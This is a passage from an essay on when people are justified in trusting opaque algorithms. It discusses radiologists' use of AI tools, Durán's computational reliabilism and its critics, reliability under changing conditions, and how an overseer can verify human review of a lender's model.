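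The bone age specialists had only one X-ray per child, which they compared with a textbook that shows a typical hand for each year of age. When one radiologist estimated eight or nine years and the tool estimated nearly ten, she went back to the same X-ray and textbook, learned nothing new and kept her estimate. She also could not see how anyone would justify an answer like "11 years 8 months".

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors matter: whether the tool reduces the professional's uncertainty, how much time the professional has, and how much other evidence they can consult. This is plausible, but the three departments differ in all these respects, so comparing them cannot show which factor matters most. The study also lacks long-term results for patients, so it is unclear whether the lung radiologists' diagnoses improved or whether their colleagues were wrong to ignore the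 tools.

Published tests don't settle this either. The bone age tool agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases, but only on whether a child's development was normal. If the normal range for a child is 7 to 11 years, estimates of 8 and 10 both count as normal. So a tool can do very well in such a test and still disagree with its users about the age most of the time.

Some of the opacity at the hospital was avoidable. The radiologists who assessed bone age wanted to know whether the tool relied on the wrist or the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues found in published papers that the underlying algorithm could produce maps of the areas that most influenced its output, but the hospital's version did not include this feature. Such a map is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong, but it would have addressed the radiologists' question.

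AI has become more capable since this fieldwork. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) describes tools that match or exceed radiologists' performance, although it also gives a forecast that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over three decades. As tools improve, routinely dismissing their results becomes riskier. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports a proposal to separate the roles of AI and radiologists more clearly. AI could prepare a case for the radiologist, assist after the radiologist's diagnosis, or handle routine cases alone. If it works alone, nobody re-examines the spots it marks, and the hospital has to rely on evidence that the tool is generally right.

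### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán argues that such evidence can be enough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, for example, even if they have no idea how eyes work. Applied to algorithms, this becomes computational reliabilism:

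A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.

An algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. It must also tend to be right in suitable cases that have not yet come up, so a good record is not enough. Durán contrasts reliability with justification through transparency, which requires tracing how the algorithm's inner workings led to the output.

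People cannot observe this tendency directly, so they need signs of it. Durán calls these reliability indicators and divides them into three types:

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error handling, data quality, validation, and whether similar methods have worked before | Comparing a predicted course of disease with records of earlier patients |
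| Scientific practice | Whether experts have built sound concepts and theories into the system | A drug-search system that includes known links between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication and testing by the relevant community | Researchers' challenge to a drug that the system had proposed for COVID-19 |

The outside tests of the sepsis alarm would belong to the first type. Durán argues that high accuracy alone is not enough, and illustrates this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals from identity photographs. They used over 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán treats this as the share of correct classifications, but an AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, accuracy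 fell to 48%, so the first result was not just an artefact of the training method.

Durán still considers the network unreliable, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the system connected faces with accepted knowledge about them. The example shows why he wants several types of indicator. But using several makes his theory harder to apply, since he offers no rule for weighing them when they conflict. A manager whose model does very well in tests but has little theory behind it, as is common in machine learning, gets no clear answer about whether the model is reliable.

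Under this theory, someone can also be justified in a belief without knowing it. On a strict reading, if a model happens to be reliable, a clerk is justified in believing every score it produces, even if the clerk has never checked its reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán's work, argues that responsible users cannot simply assume that results are correct and must assess whether the system deserves trust. An overseer needs at least that assessment, because an audit examines what the organisation knew.

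### Reliable on average, wrong in one case

A model that is reliable overall can be unreliable for people like the one it is judging. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) describes an image model that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses when researchers rotated the vehicles. For example, it labelled an overturned fire engine as a bobsled. Buijsman concludes that reliability should be measured over inputs similar to the one at hand.

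Suppose the invented lender's network is right about 9,300 of 10,000 past borrowers, or 93%, but only 240 of the 400 who were self-employed, or 60%. The second figure is more relevant to a self-employed applicant. But she may also be under 30 and new to the city, and perhaps only 20 past borrowers were like her in all three ways. A rate of 60% among 20 people has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points among 400. The lender also does not know which similarities affect the network's predictions. A person can easily recognise an overturned fire engine, but the model relied on something that changed when the vehicle turned over. The lender can therefore only guess which past borrowers to compare with the applicant.

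Even a reliable figure for a loan applicant's group would not tell her why the lender refused her. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the patient and her doctor cannot find this out, she cannot object that her priorities are different. The model's record of success doesn't help, because she might dispute what counts as success.

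In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer several such criticisms. They say that doctors must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. They also object that transparency leads to a regress, since the method that explains an algorithm is often another algorithm that needs justifying. These are fair points about whether to believe a diagnosis, but they do not give the patient the reasons behind a recommendation, which reliabilism is not meant to provide.

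Humphreys, whose definition of opacity influenced this debate, argued that a single error can be serious enough that we should no longer judge a system reliable, even if the error barely changes its average accuracy. For example, a face-recognition system might be right almost every time and then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that the answer depends on whether the error was random. His test is to run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If a random fault affects one run in a million, the chance that it affects two independent runs is one in a trillion, so an error that recurs is almost certainly systematic. A full trace is useful here because it makes it possible to repeat the run. However, a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer every time,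 so although the test will identify a hardware glitch, nearly every mistake the network has learned will count as systematic.

When a system makes systematic errors, Durán looks for a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is NarxCare, an American system that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán concludes that nobody had checked whether the system could tell whom a drug was for. He is correct, but this diagnosis came too late for the patient. To contest the flag, she had to know which prescriptions had counted against her.

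### When conditions change

Véliz and colleagues also imagine a cancer model that has learned to predict serious disease when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. These predictions are reasonable at first. If the factory closes five years later, the model may keep making them, and patients may have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. The hospital may not notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake.

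Buijsman gives examples from the pandemic, when models that predicted demand failed because people suddenly bought large amounts of hand gel and face masks. Fraud detection models flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, though many honest customers were making them. A system can also fail when it is used in another country. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

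Durán accepts that reliability can be local and temporary. He proposes stating the conditions under which a system is reliable and tracking whether they still hold. For example, a face-recognition system might be reliable only for uncovered faces, so its users should stop relying on it when people start wearing masks. The Danish filter for signed documents enforces such a condition automatically.

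This works if somebody knows which conditions matter. Anyone can see that a mask covers a face, but the hospital would not think to watch the factory unless it knew that its model uses the patient's address. Visible criteria would help, as they did with the pneumonia model, where doctors could see that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk and recognised that this was misleading. With an opaque model, the hospital has to monitor results for many groups and hope that the affected one is among them.

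People may also stop checking a model's output. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a system is, and suggest that transparency might protect against it. *Critical Engagement* (2025) adds that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can use it to improve their own judgement. The lung radiologists engaged with their tool without this understanding, but they had detailed scans and could examine the exact spot it had marked.

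### What an overseer can check instead

The hypothetical lender could limit its network in similar ways. It could send applicants with no credit history to a loan officer, freeze the model between approved retrainings, check incomes against payslips, and let the officer reconsider refusals or suspend the network. An overseer could verify all of this from the records. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, among other things, the power to override or stop the system. The payslip check would also catch some wrong inputs that studying the network's criteria would miss.

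The loan officer cannot check a refusal as easily as a Danish case worker checks a signature, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could test how accurately the network scores such applicants by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it lends to 200 applicants whom the network scored below 0.5, and 150 repay. The network's scores implied that fewer than 100 would. The overseer then has a strong reason to suspend the network or change the threshold, even without knowing any of the network's criteria.

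An overseer can also check whether the loan officer's review is genuine. The hospital's radiologists formed an opinion before they saw the tool's result. If the lender adopts this order and logs the officer's first opinion, the network's score and the final decision, the overseer can look at the cases where the first opinion differed from the score. An officer who switches to match the score in 98 of 100 such cases is probably just following it, and one who never switches is probably ignoring it. If the officer falls between these extremes, the overseer can ask what the officer examined before deciding. The officer can then give the refused applicant a reason she can dispute, provided the officer decided for that reason and did not make it up to fit the score.
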